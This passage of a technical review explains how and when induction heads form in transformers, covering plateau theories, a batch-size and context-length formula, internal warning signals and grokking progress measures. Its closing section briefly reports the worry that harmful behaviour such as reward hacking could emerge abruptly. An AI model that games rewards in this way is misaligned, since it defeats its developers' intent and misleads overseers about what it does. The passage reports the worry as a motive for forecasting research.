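The accuracy curve in Reddy's *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (2024) shows a similar first stage. The task resembles the image-label tasks. The model sees eight items, each followed by its label, and must then label a ninth item that matches one of them. There are 32 possible labels. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Its accuracy first rose slowly from 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8, as it learned to pick any label in the context, and then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

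Reddy reduced the model to three numbers. Call them *p*, the strength of each label's attention to the item before it; *m*, the strength of matching in the second layer; and *c*, how strongly the classifier favours a label that the second layer passes to it. For *N* pairs in the context and *L* possible labels:

*y* = *m* × e^*p* / (e^*p* + *N*)

*z* = *c* × (e^*y* − 1) / (e^*y* + 2*N*)

*z*′ = *c* × e^*y* / (e^*y* + 2*N*)

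loss = ln(1 + (*N* − 1)e^(−*z*) + (*L* − *N*)e^(−*z*′))

Here *y* is the attention score of the right label, *z* is that label's lead over the other labels in the context, and *z*′ is its lead over labels that are not in the context. All three start at zero, where the loss is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. *c* can grow even without any matching, because it raises *z*′. This lowers the loss towards ln 8, or 2.08 nats, the loss of a model that chooses evenly among the eight labels in the context.

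To lower the loss further, the model has to increase *z*. While *p* and *m* are small, *z* is approximately *cm*/((*N* + 1)(2*N* + 1)), or *cm*/153 for eight pairs. This has the same form as the two-weight model, with a small constant in front. Since *c* has already grown by then, *m* begins to grow without being held back by a small *c*, and the loss soon falls steeply.

The equations therefore predict that the network will have difficulty learning the task if the first stage is impossible. When there are only eight labels and every context contains all of them, picking any label from the context is no better than guessing, so increasing *c* alone does not help. Reddy tested this in a reduced network that kept a full classifier. Two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly settled on a worse one. The full network also learned the task reliably when there were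 more labels than pairs, but not when the numbers were equal. This is one of the few cases in which a researcher derived a prediction from such equations and confirmed it in a less simplified network.

A language model can always gain something by favouring tokens from the context, because its vocabulary is far larger than the set of tokens in any one text. But many language models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them. Reddy points out that this could align the output with the context from the start, in which case these models may not need this first stage.

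### What teaches the first layer

The first layer has to learn that the previous token is the relevant one. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, explain where that information comes from. In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token. The pattern of these dependencies is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities differ. If every token depends on the one before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and the solution is an induction head.

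"How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent" proves that the gradient on the first layer's attention measures how much the tokens at two positions reveal about each other, a quantity called χ²-mutual information. It is largest between a token and the one it directly depends on, because each further step can only lose information. In a sequence made from two symbols, where each position repeats the previous symbol 90 percent of the time, the χ²-mutual information is 0.64 between neighbours, 0.41 two steps apart and 0.26 three steps apart. Training therefore pushes the head most strongly towards the previous token.

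The proof applies to a simplified two-layer transformer, but Nichani and colleagues also trained such models on sequences of 20 tokens and found the predicted pattern in their weights. Their proof assumes contexts much longer than the number of symbols, while Bietti and colleagues need contexts much shorter than that number. An account that works in both settings is more likely to hold for language, where short texts have far fewer tokens than the vocabulary but long texts come closer to its size.

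In the tasks of Bietti and colleagues, as in Markov chains, attending to the previous token is useful only for the induction circuit, which is probably why the previous-token head in the first layer forms last. Previous-token heads have other uses in ordinary text, so this order doesn't reliably predict what will form first in a language model.

### A wait that grows with the square of the context

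In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive how long the circuit takes to form when all the weights change together, for a task with *N* item-label pairs and a query. Proofs that assume the layers are trained one at a time can't give this time.

Their model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output. It keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream. With vectors of length *D*, the model has 28*D*² weights (28,672 for *D* = 32), but they prove that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large *D* is.

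The proof relies on symmetry in the data. Rotating all the items leaves the data statistically unchanged, so the average gradient can't favour any direction in the space of items. Each block of weights can therefore only become a multiple of one fixed matrix, or a mixture of two, and there are 19 multipliers in total. The proof assumes that the weights start at exactly zero and that the gradients are averaged over all possible data.

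By the end of training, only three of the 19 multipliers had grown large, and they correspond exactly to the three parts of an induction head. When the researchers trained these three alone, the loss curve looked almost the same, except that the drop came slightly sooner, so the other 16 evidently did not help build the head. A standard attention-only transformer with random initial weights and an ordinary optimiser developed the same structure, with some noise, so this part of the theory does not depend entirely on the simplified model.

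For the timing, Muşat and colleagues allow only the three multipliers to change. They also assume that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the query always matches the last pair. They count each part as having emerged when its multiplier passes ½, and prove the following:

| Part | Order | Time to emerge grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | First | *N* |
| Matching | Second | *N*² |
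| Attention from each label to its item | Third | *N*² |

Copying starts from an average over the whole context, in which the right label's share is about 1/(2*N*) for *N* item-label pairs. The signal for matching is diluted twice, because the second layer gives the right label only a small share of its attention, and the first layer has added only a little information about the item to that label. The signal is therefore proportional to 1/*N*², and the wait is proportional to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs should make the wait about four times as long.

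The three parts pass the threshold of ½ well before the head works. With 16 pairs, a first-layer score of ½ raises the last label's attention to its item from about 3 percent to 5 percent. By the same equations, for large *N*, the parts pass the threshold at about 0.7*N*, *N*² and 1.7*N*² units of time, but attention becomes sharp only at around 2.5*N*². The quadratic rule still holds, although attention maps would show little of the order in the table. This may be why Reddy saw the attention patterns of both layers appear together.

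The researchers confirmed the quadratic growth only in simulations of the three-number model. A separate group provided better evidence that it applies more widely by measuring the plateau in ordinary small transformers.

### Sparse attention and the benefit of repetition

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, argue that abrupt learning is likely whenever a head must concentrate its attention on a few tokens out of many. Their theoretical model has one attention layer and a weight matrix. Its input is *T* random vectors of length *d*, and the correct output depends only on the last one. The model has to learn both to attend to that vector and to compute the output from it.

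If *w* measures how far the matrix has moved in the right direction, and *q* is the extra attention score of the last position, then near the start

rate of change of *w* = (1 + *q*) / (*T*√*d*)

rate of change of *q* = *w* / (*T*√*d*)

Attention and the matrix both start at zero. The matrix begins to learn immediately but slowly, and attention can learn only once the matrix has begun to. After that, each speeds up the other. Zucchet and colleagues compare this feedback to deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together. The two-weight model is the smallest such network. The length of the plateau should be proportional to *T*√*d*, apart from a logarithmic factor, and simulations of the model match this almost exactly.

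In a two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the plateau also grew with *T* and *d*, but with exponents of 0.80 instead of 1 for *T* and 1.29 instead of 0.5 for *d*. The theory correctly predicts which changes lengthen the plateau, but it can't predict the exponents for a new architecture.

They then trained transformers on a task that requires an induction head, in which the model sees pairs of tokens and must give the partner of one of them. The time to reach 5 percent accuracy followed

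plateau ≈ 0.55 × (number of different tokens)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times as long. This is fairly close to the factor of 4 Muşat and colleagues derive, given that these models also had feed-forward parts and normalisation. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the exponent is so high because two sparse attention patterns must develop together, essentially the explanation Muşat and colleagues give.

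Their theory also explains why repetition helps. If the relevant token occurs *B* times in the context, an untrained head already gives it *B*/*T* of its attention, and the plateau is *B* times shorter. In the task with pairs, repetition within the context made learning up to four times as fast. The theory thus offers a mechanism for the effect of bursty data that Chan and colleagues found with handwritten characters.

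Repeating a token across the training data also helps, for a less obvious reason. The model learns what to do with the frequent token first. That alone is enough to teach it where to look, and better attention then speeds up learning for all the other tokens. If the special token appears in the relevant position with probability *p*, the plateau is proportional to

*T*√*d* / √(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²)

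With *d* = 64 and *p* = 0.2, the plateau is about 1.8 times shorter than without repetition. In the task with pairs, frequent tokens made learning about twice as fast.

Too much repetition gives the model a shortcut that fails on contexts without repeats. If the queried token usually occurs several times in the context with the same partner, the model can choose the most common partner. Repeating tokens across the data also slows later learning, even in the theoretical model. Zucchet and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of repetition as temporary, which helps reconcile it with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that training on repeated texts damages copying.

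### Activity during the plateau

In all of these equations, the parts of the circuit keep growing throughout the plateau, even though the loss barely changes. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, observed this directly in small transformers trained on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17).

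The model quickly learned to copy the first number but got most of the rest wrong. Within about 50 steps, it was repeating itself, with around 80 percent of its outputs the same as the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell, but the share of attention on the right positions rose steadily and the repetition began to fade before the loss suddenly dropped.

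Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was slowing the model's learning by multiplying the attention on the right positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau and kept the cosine similarity below about 0.6, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau. When they supplied the attention weights and embeddings from a fully trained model, the plateau disappeared. Supplying a trained feed-forward part, or trained embeddings alone, made little difference.

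Gopalani and Hu's main model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Reddy attributes the sharp drop partly to several nested softmax functions, but models without softmax also learn abruptly. Softmax therefore can't be necessary, although it may well make the drop sharper or the plateau longer. Multiplication between parts of the model is enough, as in the two-weight model. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why the repetition arises, or why the right attention takes longer to learn on some tasks than on others.

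They looked for the same symptoms in language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the vectors behind successive output tokens rose from 0.4–0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2-7B, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. So language models pass through a similar state early in training. But the main arithmetic model had only one layer and could not have formed an induction circuit, so the end of this state is not by itself a sign that induction heads are forming.

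### Where the assumptions matter

Most of the theory describes plain gradient descent, in which a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. Language models are normally trained with Adam or a variant, which scales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. Weights with small but consistent gradients can therefore move much faster than the theory predicts. Zucchet and colleagues found that replacing Adam with plain gradient descent delayed the drop considerably and made the delay depend more on the difficulty of the task. Plateaus still occur with Adam, as in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, so the optimiser mainly affects how long they last.

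The assumption of small or zero initial weights seems less serious. Random initial weights also produce nearly even attention, and Aoyama and colleagues found that the emergence point in their GPT-2 models hardly varied between random seeds. However, the theories don't account for the number of heads. With one head per layer, the circuit has to develop from that head's initial weights. A language model has many heads, some of which may start slightly closer to the right pattern, and this probably shortens the plateau.

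The artificial data are a bigger problem. In these tasks, almost everything the model can learn depends on the circuit, so the loss curve stays flat until the circuit forms. A language model can improve in many other ways in the meantime, which is why its phase change appears as a small bump on a falling curve. The tasks also always put the answer in the context, so extra tokens are only distractions. In ordinary text, a longer context contains more repeats worth copying, and it has the opposite effect on when induction heads form.

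## Predicting when induction heads will form

The equations for the plateau explain why induction heads form abruptly, but they can't predict when the heads will form in a language model, because the waiting times they give depend on the task and the architecture. Researchers have tried two approaches that are more practical. One uses a formula based only on settings chosen before training, and the other looks inside the model for changes that come shortly before the heads form.

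### A formula from batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to 35 models. They trained 29 of these themselves, using GPT-2 models with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters and 1 billion tokens of English web text for each. They varied the context length and the batch size, the number of texts per training step. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of its highest prefix-matching score, covering the flat start, the rise and the levelling off. The emergence point is the bend between the first two segments.

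For batch size *B* and context length *C*, a regression on logarithms gave

steps = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Each step covers *B* × *C* tokens, so

tokens = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before induction heads form by 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by 55 percent. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35 percent and raises the tokens by 30 percent. Increasing either setting therefore makes the heads form earlier when measured in steps but later when measured in tokens.

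The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well the formula predicts. Aoyama and colleagues calculated it on the same models they used for the fit. Both counts are also the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the counts would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the steps badly. In a stricter test, where the formula had to predict only the steps for models left out of the fit, it explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance, depending on which seven models they left out.

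Model size made no significant difference (p = 0.97), so the formula leaves it out. The six Pythia models are good evidence for this, since they span a factor of about 100 in size and share the same settings. However, the public Pythia checkpoints from that period are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, which is too far apart to reveal a small effect. The Pythia models also differ from all the GPT-2 models in both batch size and training text, so the formula's batch-size effect could reflect differences in the text.

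This table compares the formula with the average results for the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three random seeds. The formula's values are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Batch size | Context | Steps observed | Steps from the formula | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
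| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The formula is usually within about a third of the observed value, which is decent for two inputs. But the errors aren't random. Going from 64 to 256 tokens of context cut the number of steps by a factor of three, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only 11 percent, where the formula gives 35. Batch size shows the same diminishing returns: going from 128 to 512 cut the steps by 16 percent, where the formula gives 40. (The observed values for the two largest batches are rough, because checkpoints beyond 100 million tokens were 100 million tokens apart.)

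Aoyama and colleagues noticed that the emergence point hardly moves beyond a batch size of 128. They connect this to a critical batch size, above which more text per step barely improves the step's direction. A power law can't represent these diminishing returns, so the formula should be least reliable for large batches and long contexts, which developers normally use to train large models.

Earlier emergence does not always lead to a lower final loss. With a 1,024-token context and a fixed budget of 1 billion tokens, induction heads formed in fewer steps as batch size increased, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

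### Two worked cases

Pythia used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048. The formula gives

574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

which is about 390 steps. (The unrounded coefficients give 0.86 billion.) Earlier studies put the change in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. Since the Pythia models were part of the fit, unfamiliar settings can't explain the difference, and most of it probably comes from the definition of onset: the first bend marks the start of the rise, before a score passes the threshold that Aoyama and Wilcox used.

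Measurements of Pythia 1B in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* are consistent with this. The head that became the strongest induction head gave the correct token no extra attention at step 256, but about four times the average at step 512.

The small models of the 2022 study are a harder test, because Aoyama and colleagues did not use them in the fit. They trained on about 1 million tokens per step with a context of 8,192, so the batch size was about 128:

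574,000 × 128^0.63 × 8,192^0.38 ≈ 0.37 billion tokens

This is about 360 steps. Olsson and colleagues gave two ranges, and even the lower one, 1 to 3 billion tokens, starts 2.7 times later.

One likely reason is that the 2022 models' context was four times longer than any in the fit. In the table above, a batch size of 128 with a 1,024-token context took 970 steps. If a longer context did not reduce the number of steps further, the 2022 models would also have needed about 970 steps, or 1.0 billion tokens.

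The slow warm-up could matter just as much. The learning rate of the 2022 models rose over their first 1.5 billion tokens, while the GPT-2 models finished warming up after 10 million. If the rate rose linearly and progress towards induction heads is proportional to it, the formula's 0.37 billion tokens at the full rate would become about 1.05 billion. Applying both corrections moves the prediction to about 1.8 billion tokens, in the middle of the lower range. This rough calculation, made after the fact, shows that the two causes could be large enough, but it doesn't establish that they are the right ones.

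The definition of onset explains less here than it does for Pythia. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for when accuracy on repeated random tokens begins to rise. With the 2022 settings, it gives 0.54 billion tokens, which is later than 0.37 billion but still well before the window. The training text is unlikely to be the reason, because about a tenth of it was code, which is full of repeated names and should make the heads form earlier if it has any effect.

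### Whether longer contexts bring the heads forward

Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form in fewer training steps when the context is longer. Muşat and colleagues derive the opposite, that the number of steps grows with the square of the context length, and Zucchet and colleagues measured a similar delay in small transformers on a recall task. Aoyama and colleagues' result reverses when training is measured in tokens: their GPT-2 models formed the heads at 94 million tokens with a context of 2,048, compared with 21 million with a context of 64. This explains only part of the conflict, because Muşat and colleagues' theory also measures training time in steps.

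Aoyama and colleagues suggest that lengthening the context has three effects. It puts more text into each training step, which makes the step more accurate. In natural language, it also adds repeated pairs, which reward copying. And it makes the right token harder to find, because there are more wrong ones. Muşat and colleagues assume in their proof that every step averages over all possible data, so a longer context can't make it more accurate. The answer also appears only once however long the context is, so there are no extra repeats. A longer context therefore only makes the search harder, and the induction heads form later.

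The formula provides some evidence that the extra repeats matter. If only the amount of text per step counted, batch size and context length would have the same exponent. Instead, the exponent is 0.62 for context length and 0.37 for batch size, and their 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. Halving the batch size while doubling the context length leaves the text per step unchanged but cuts the number of steps by about 16 percent.

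The two benefits of a longer context should shrink as contexts grow, because steps can only become so accurate and the reliability of repeats rises more slowly. Meanwhile, the difficulty of finding the right token keeps growing. Beyond some length, a longer context should therefore increase even the number of steps before the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues saw a hint of this in runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where the heads seemed to emerge later again at the longest contexts. They don't know whether the harder search caused this or whether it would happen in other settings. If it does, the formula describes only shorter contexts and predicts a change in the wrong direction for the longest ones.

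### How much repetition the heads need

The formula also applies only to models that form induction heads. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, it predicts that the heads will form at about 9 million tokens, but the model trained with those settings had formed none after 1 billion. Aoyama and colleagues left such models out of the fit. Predicting whether the heads will form at all requires looking at the training text.

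They first tested this by sorting natural text into chunks of 64 tokens and varying the proportion of chunks with at least one repeated pair. When only 30 percent of chunks had one, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who delayed the heads by ignoring influential repetitive texts and brought them forward by showing those texts twice. Both results may be right, because a score that starts rising at the same time but climbs more slowly will reach any given level later. With so few settings, Aoyama and colleagues could also have missed a real effect on the starting point (the correlation was −0.64). Either way, predicting when the heads will be strong, and not just when they will start to form, requires knowing about the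 data as well as the batch size and context.

For a more exact test, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens in a text that have already occurred in it. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If each word counts as one token, "Mrs Dursley slept. Mrs Dursley woke" has six tokens. The second "Mrs" and the second "Dursley" are repeats, so the frequency is 2/6. "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" both times, but "Dursley" is followed by "slept" and then by "woke", so the reliability is 1/2.

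They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set the two quantities to chosen values, and trained 60 small models on the results. Heads formed when both values were high enough. The fitted boundary, at which the best head reaches a predicted prefix-matching score of 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form at a frequency of 0.01, repeats would have to be 89 percent reliable, while at a frequency of 0.9 they would have to be only 16 percent reliable. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the values swapped, but heads formed only on the first. This makes sense, because a head that copies from unreliable repeats will mostly be wrong.

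The boundary does not hold for real text. Aoyama and colleagues measured both quantities in several public collections, using GPT-2's tokenizer. The table compares their averages with the reliability that the boundary would require, which is again calculated rather than measured.

| Text collection | Context | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
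| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dolma | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC-100 falls short at both lengths, by a factor of four at 64 tokens. Yet Aoyama and colleagues trained all their GPT-2 models on it, and induction heads formed at both lengths. In the artificial text, no heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, even with very frequent repeats.

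A probable explanation is that averages don't show how unevenly real text repeats. In the artificial text, every token had the same chance of recurring. In 64-token chunks of CC-100, the standard deviation of reliability is larger than its mean, so some chunks must repeat far more reliably than the average, and a model could learn to copy from those. The artificial text also had a smaller vocabulary, and only the second half of each sequence had the chosen amount of repetition. The experiment is good evidence that both quantities matter, but its numbers can't be used to check a real dataset.

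Other properties of the text matter mainly near the boundary. In a further experiment with fully synthetic text, Aoyama and colleagues varied three features of natural language: dependence between neighbouring tokens, categories of tokens that behave alike, and a few very common tokens among many rare ones. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the text had all three features. With both values at 0.9, dependence between neighbours was enough.

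When the generating process had no such dependence, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with the most repetition, but measures of copying and recall rose in some of these models. They may have learned to copy in a way that the prefix-matching score does not detect. If so, a forecast of that score would miss this copying.

### Measuring how freely the weights can vary

A signal measured inside the model could in principle account for factors the formula omits, such as warm-up and data. To be useful as a warning, it would have to change before induction heads form, be computable without later checkpoints, and stay unchanged when no heads are going to form.

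The best-developed candidate is the local learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the set of good nearby weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value, and call the volume of this set *V*(ε). Then, for very small ε,

local learning coefficient = −log₂(*V*(ε/2) / *V*(ε))

With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the good weights span an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε shrinks it by a factor of √2, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the valley is flatter and the coefficient is 1/4. If *w* has no effect on the loss, the coefficient is 0. The two-weight model of the plateau, with its loss of ½(1 − *ab*)², has a coefficient of 1/2 rather than 1, because the weights can slide along the curve *ab* = 1 without changing the loss. A low coefficient means many directions in weight space leave the loss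 nearly unchanged. One can also read the coefficient as a measure of complexity, since specifying a model with a low coefficient takes less precision.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a transformer, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start at a checkpoint, take many small noisy training steps while a penalty pulls the weights back, and measure how much worse the loss is on average:

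estimate = constant × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The theory applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. In practice the estimates are stable when the pull is strong enough, but no one has fully explained why.

The five stages of training mentioned earlier come from this method. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They placed the boundaries between stages where the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for what else had changed.

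| Steps | Coefficient | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Learns which tokens follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common phrases and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | No clear trend | Nothing significant found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. The coefficient begins to fall about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads form, so the fall might serve as a warning, but Hoogland and colleagues did not test this. They smoothed the whole curve before looking for level stretches, so later checkpoints helped to determine each boundary. Someone watching the run live would recognise a turning point only after the curve had moved away from it. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints,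 the amount of smoothing, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as level.

A fall in the coefficient isn't specific to induction heads either. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context. Its coefficient fell for a long stretch after it had learned the task, while many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero and it got worse at handling unusual inputs. In three of the five language model runs, the method also split the last stage into further stages that matched no known change in the model. Hoogland and colleagues expect the method to detect only large changes.

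Computing time is another obstacle. The full set of estimates for the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 1-billion-parameter model would take around 67,000 hours. Using fewer samples would make the procedure much faster. For the additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues got the time down to about 2 hours per run on a different type of processor.

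They also found an earlier sign that doesn't rely on the coefficient. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream during the second stage, thousands of steps before prefix-matching scores rose. The paper says this happened before any measurable change in attention, although some first-layer heads were already attending slightly more to the previous token in that stage. It would be interesting to know how many other pairs of heads showed the same sign but never formed an induction circuit.

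### Following one head at a time

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures the coefficient separately for each head in the same kind of two-layer model, by varying that head's weights and holding the rest fixed. This gives each head its own curve, whereas a coefficient for the whole model can't show which part is changing.

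The curves started out alike and then separated by type of head. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone recovered the types that the researchers had identified by other means, including previous-token heads and induction heads. Induction heads ended with low values, as expected of a simple rule, while heads that had memorised many common phrases ended with high values.

The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient when it was estimated on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. Removing each head in turn confirmed this, as the head with the higher value mattered most for repeats involving punctuation and special characters. The prediction concerned the head's function and did not address when it would form.

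The grouping used each head's curve over all of training, so it can't serve as a forecast. To test whether it could, one would have to cut the curves off before the heads formed and check whether the future induction heads already stood out. Wang and colleagues also can't guarantee the estimated values, though they have some reason to trust how the estimates rank the heads.

The same study found that layers may begin working together in other ways before induction heads form. Around the stage when previous-token heads appear, heads in both layers seemed to start jointly predicting longer phrases. An internal signal that responds to any cooperation between layers could therefore also respond to this earlier change. The finding lends some support to the idea that induction heads are one result of a broader change, although the evidence comes from very small models.

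### A head's outputs spread out before it becomes an induction head

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* proposes a signal that is much cheaper to calculate. Xu ran each model on 2,000 artificial sequences, collected one head's output at the last position of each, and measured how many directions these outputs spread over. If *p_i* is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction *i*, then

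spread = exp(−sum of *p_i* × ln *p_i*)

The spread is 1 if all the outputs lie along one line and 10 if they are divided equally among ten perpendicular directions. A head that produces nearly the same output whatever it reads has a low spread. An induction head copies a different token in each sequence, so its spread should be high.

These are the values for the strongest final induction head in Pythia 1B. The last column is the head's attention to the correct token divided by its average attention to other positions.

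| Training tokens | Spread | Attention to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 billion | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

This head had passed Xu's threshold of 50 by 6.3 billion tokens. The spread had already risen about tenfold by 0.54 billion, so Xu describes it as leading by a factor of about 12 in tokens. But there is no measurement of this head between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, and Xu's separate check found a strong induction head by 2.1 billion. If that was the same head, the lead is at most a factor of four.

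Xu reports that the spread was high at or before the threshold crossing in all ten of the final induction heads examined, across Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. "At or before" is a weak condition when checkpoints are so far apart. In both OLMo and OLMoE, at least one of the final induction heads had already passed the threshold at the first public checkpoint, so the data can't show whether its spread rose before the crossing.

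The larger problem is that Xu chose the ten heads because they ended up as induction heads. The sample therefore can't show how often the signal appears in heads that don't become induction heads, and Xu gives no false-alarm rate. That rate may well be high, because attention sinks also have a high spread before they form, often for longer than induction heads do, and so do some heads in the first two layers that never specialise in induction. Finished Pythia 1B has about 74 attention sinks and three induction heads by Xu's criteria. If high spread triggered one warning for each of these heads and none for any others, 96 percent of the warnings about induction heads would be false. Xu acknowledges that the spread indicates specialised computation in general, and uses attention patterns to identify the kind.

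Attention patterns alone may give almost as much warning. The threshold of 50 is very strict. When Xu measured attention to randomly chosen positions in Pythia 1B, 99 percent of the scores were below about 2 at every checkpoint tested, from step 1,000 onwards. If the noise was similar at 1.07 billion tokens, the score of 3.9 already stood out from it, only one checkpoint after the spread had risen. Frequent measurements of the prefix-matching score may therefore give better warning than either internal signal, because they take little compute and are specific to induction heads. But they work only because researchers already know what an induction head looks like.

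## What the case implies for predicting other capability jumps

Researchers have no equivalent of the prefix-matching score for an ability that no one has described yet. Olsson and colleagues had this problem in mind when they studied the phase change. They argued that networks sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, during training or as developers make them larger, and that harmful behaviour could emerge the same way, leaving researchers and society little time to prepare. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They hoped to learn about other abrupt changes by studying this one closely.

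Induction heads are evidence that abrupt changes happen, but weaker evidence that such changes catch people unprepared, because a sudden change can still be predictable. A formula that uses only batch size and context length can estimate when the heads will start to form, usually to within about a third for models like those used to derive it. But the formula came three years after the 2022 paper, and Chris Olah first found the change by looking at a loss curve after it had happened.

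Not all the abilities that people might worry about jumped when the induction heads formed. Few-shot accuracy in Pythia kept climbing long afterward, and the HAPAX models learned non-copying tasks on the normal schedule. So an abrupt change inside a model need not produce an abrupt change in what people can do with it. Induction heads may not be typical of other jumps in these respects.

### Grokking, and the progress that comes before it

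Grokking is the most closely related phenomenon that Olsson and colleagues identified. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one network that groks learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113), using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

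The finished network treats numbers as angles, as if adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It gives each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* a score of roughly

score = sum of α_*k* × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency *k* would not separate the right answer well from the wrong ones. For example, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998 at *k* = 14, but −0.99 at *k* = 35. If all five frequencies have a weight α of 1, the cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and 1.4 for this wrong one.

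Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the visible jump:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output, and so measures how well the new method works alone.
- Excluded loss removes those five and keeps the rest, and so measures how well the network could answer the training pairs by memory alone.

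The network only memorised until epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking in three stages, with weight decay pruning unneeded frequencies.

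The internal measures therefore started to move about 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell. This resembles the hidden growth during the plateau before induction heads form in small models. It is a weaker precedent for forecasting, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and someone watching the run live would not have known which ones to keep. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

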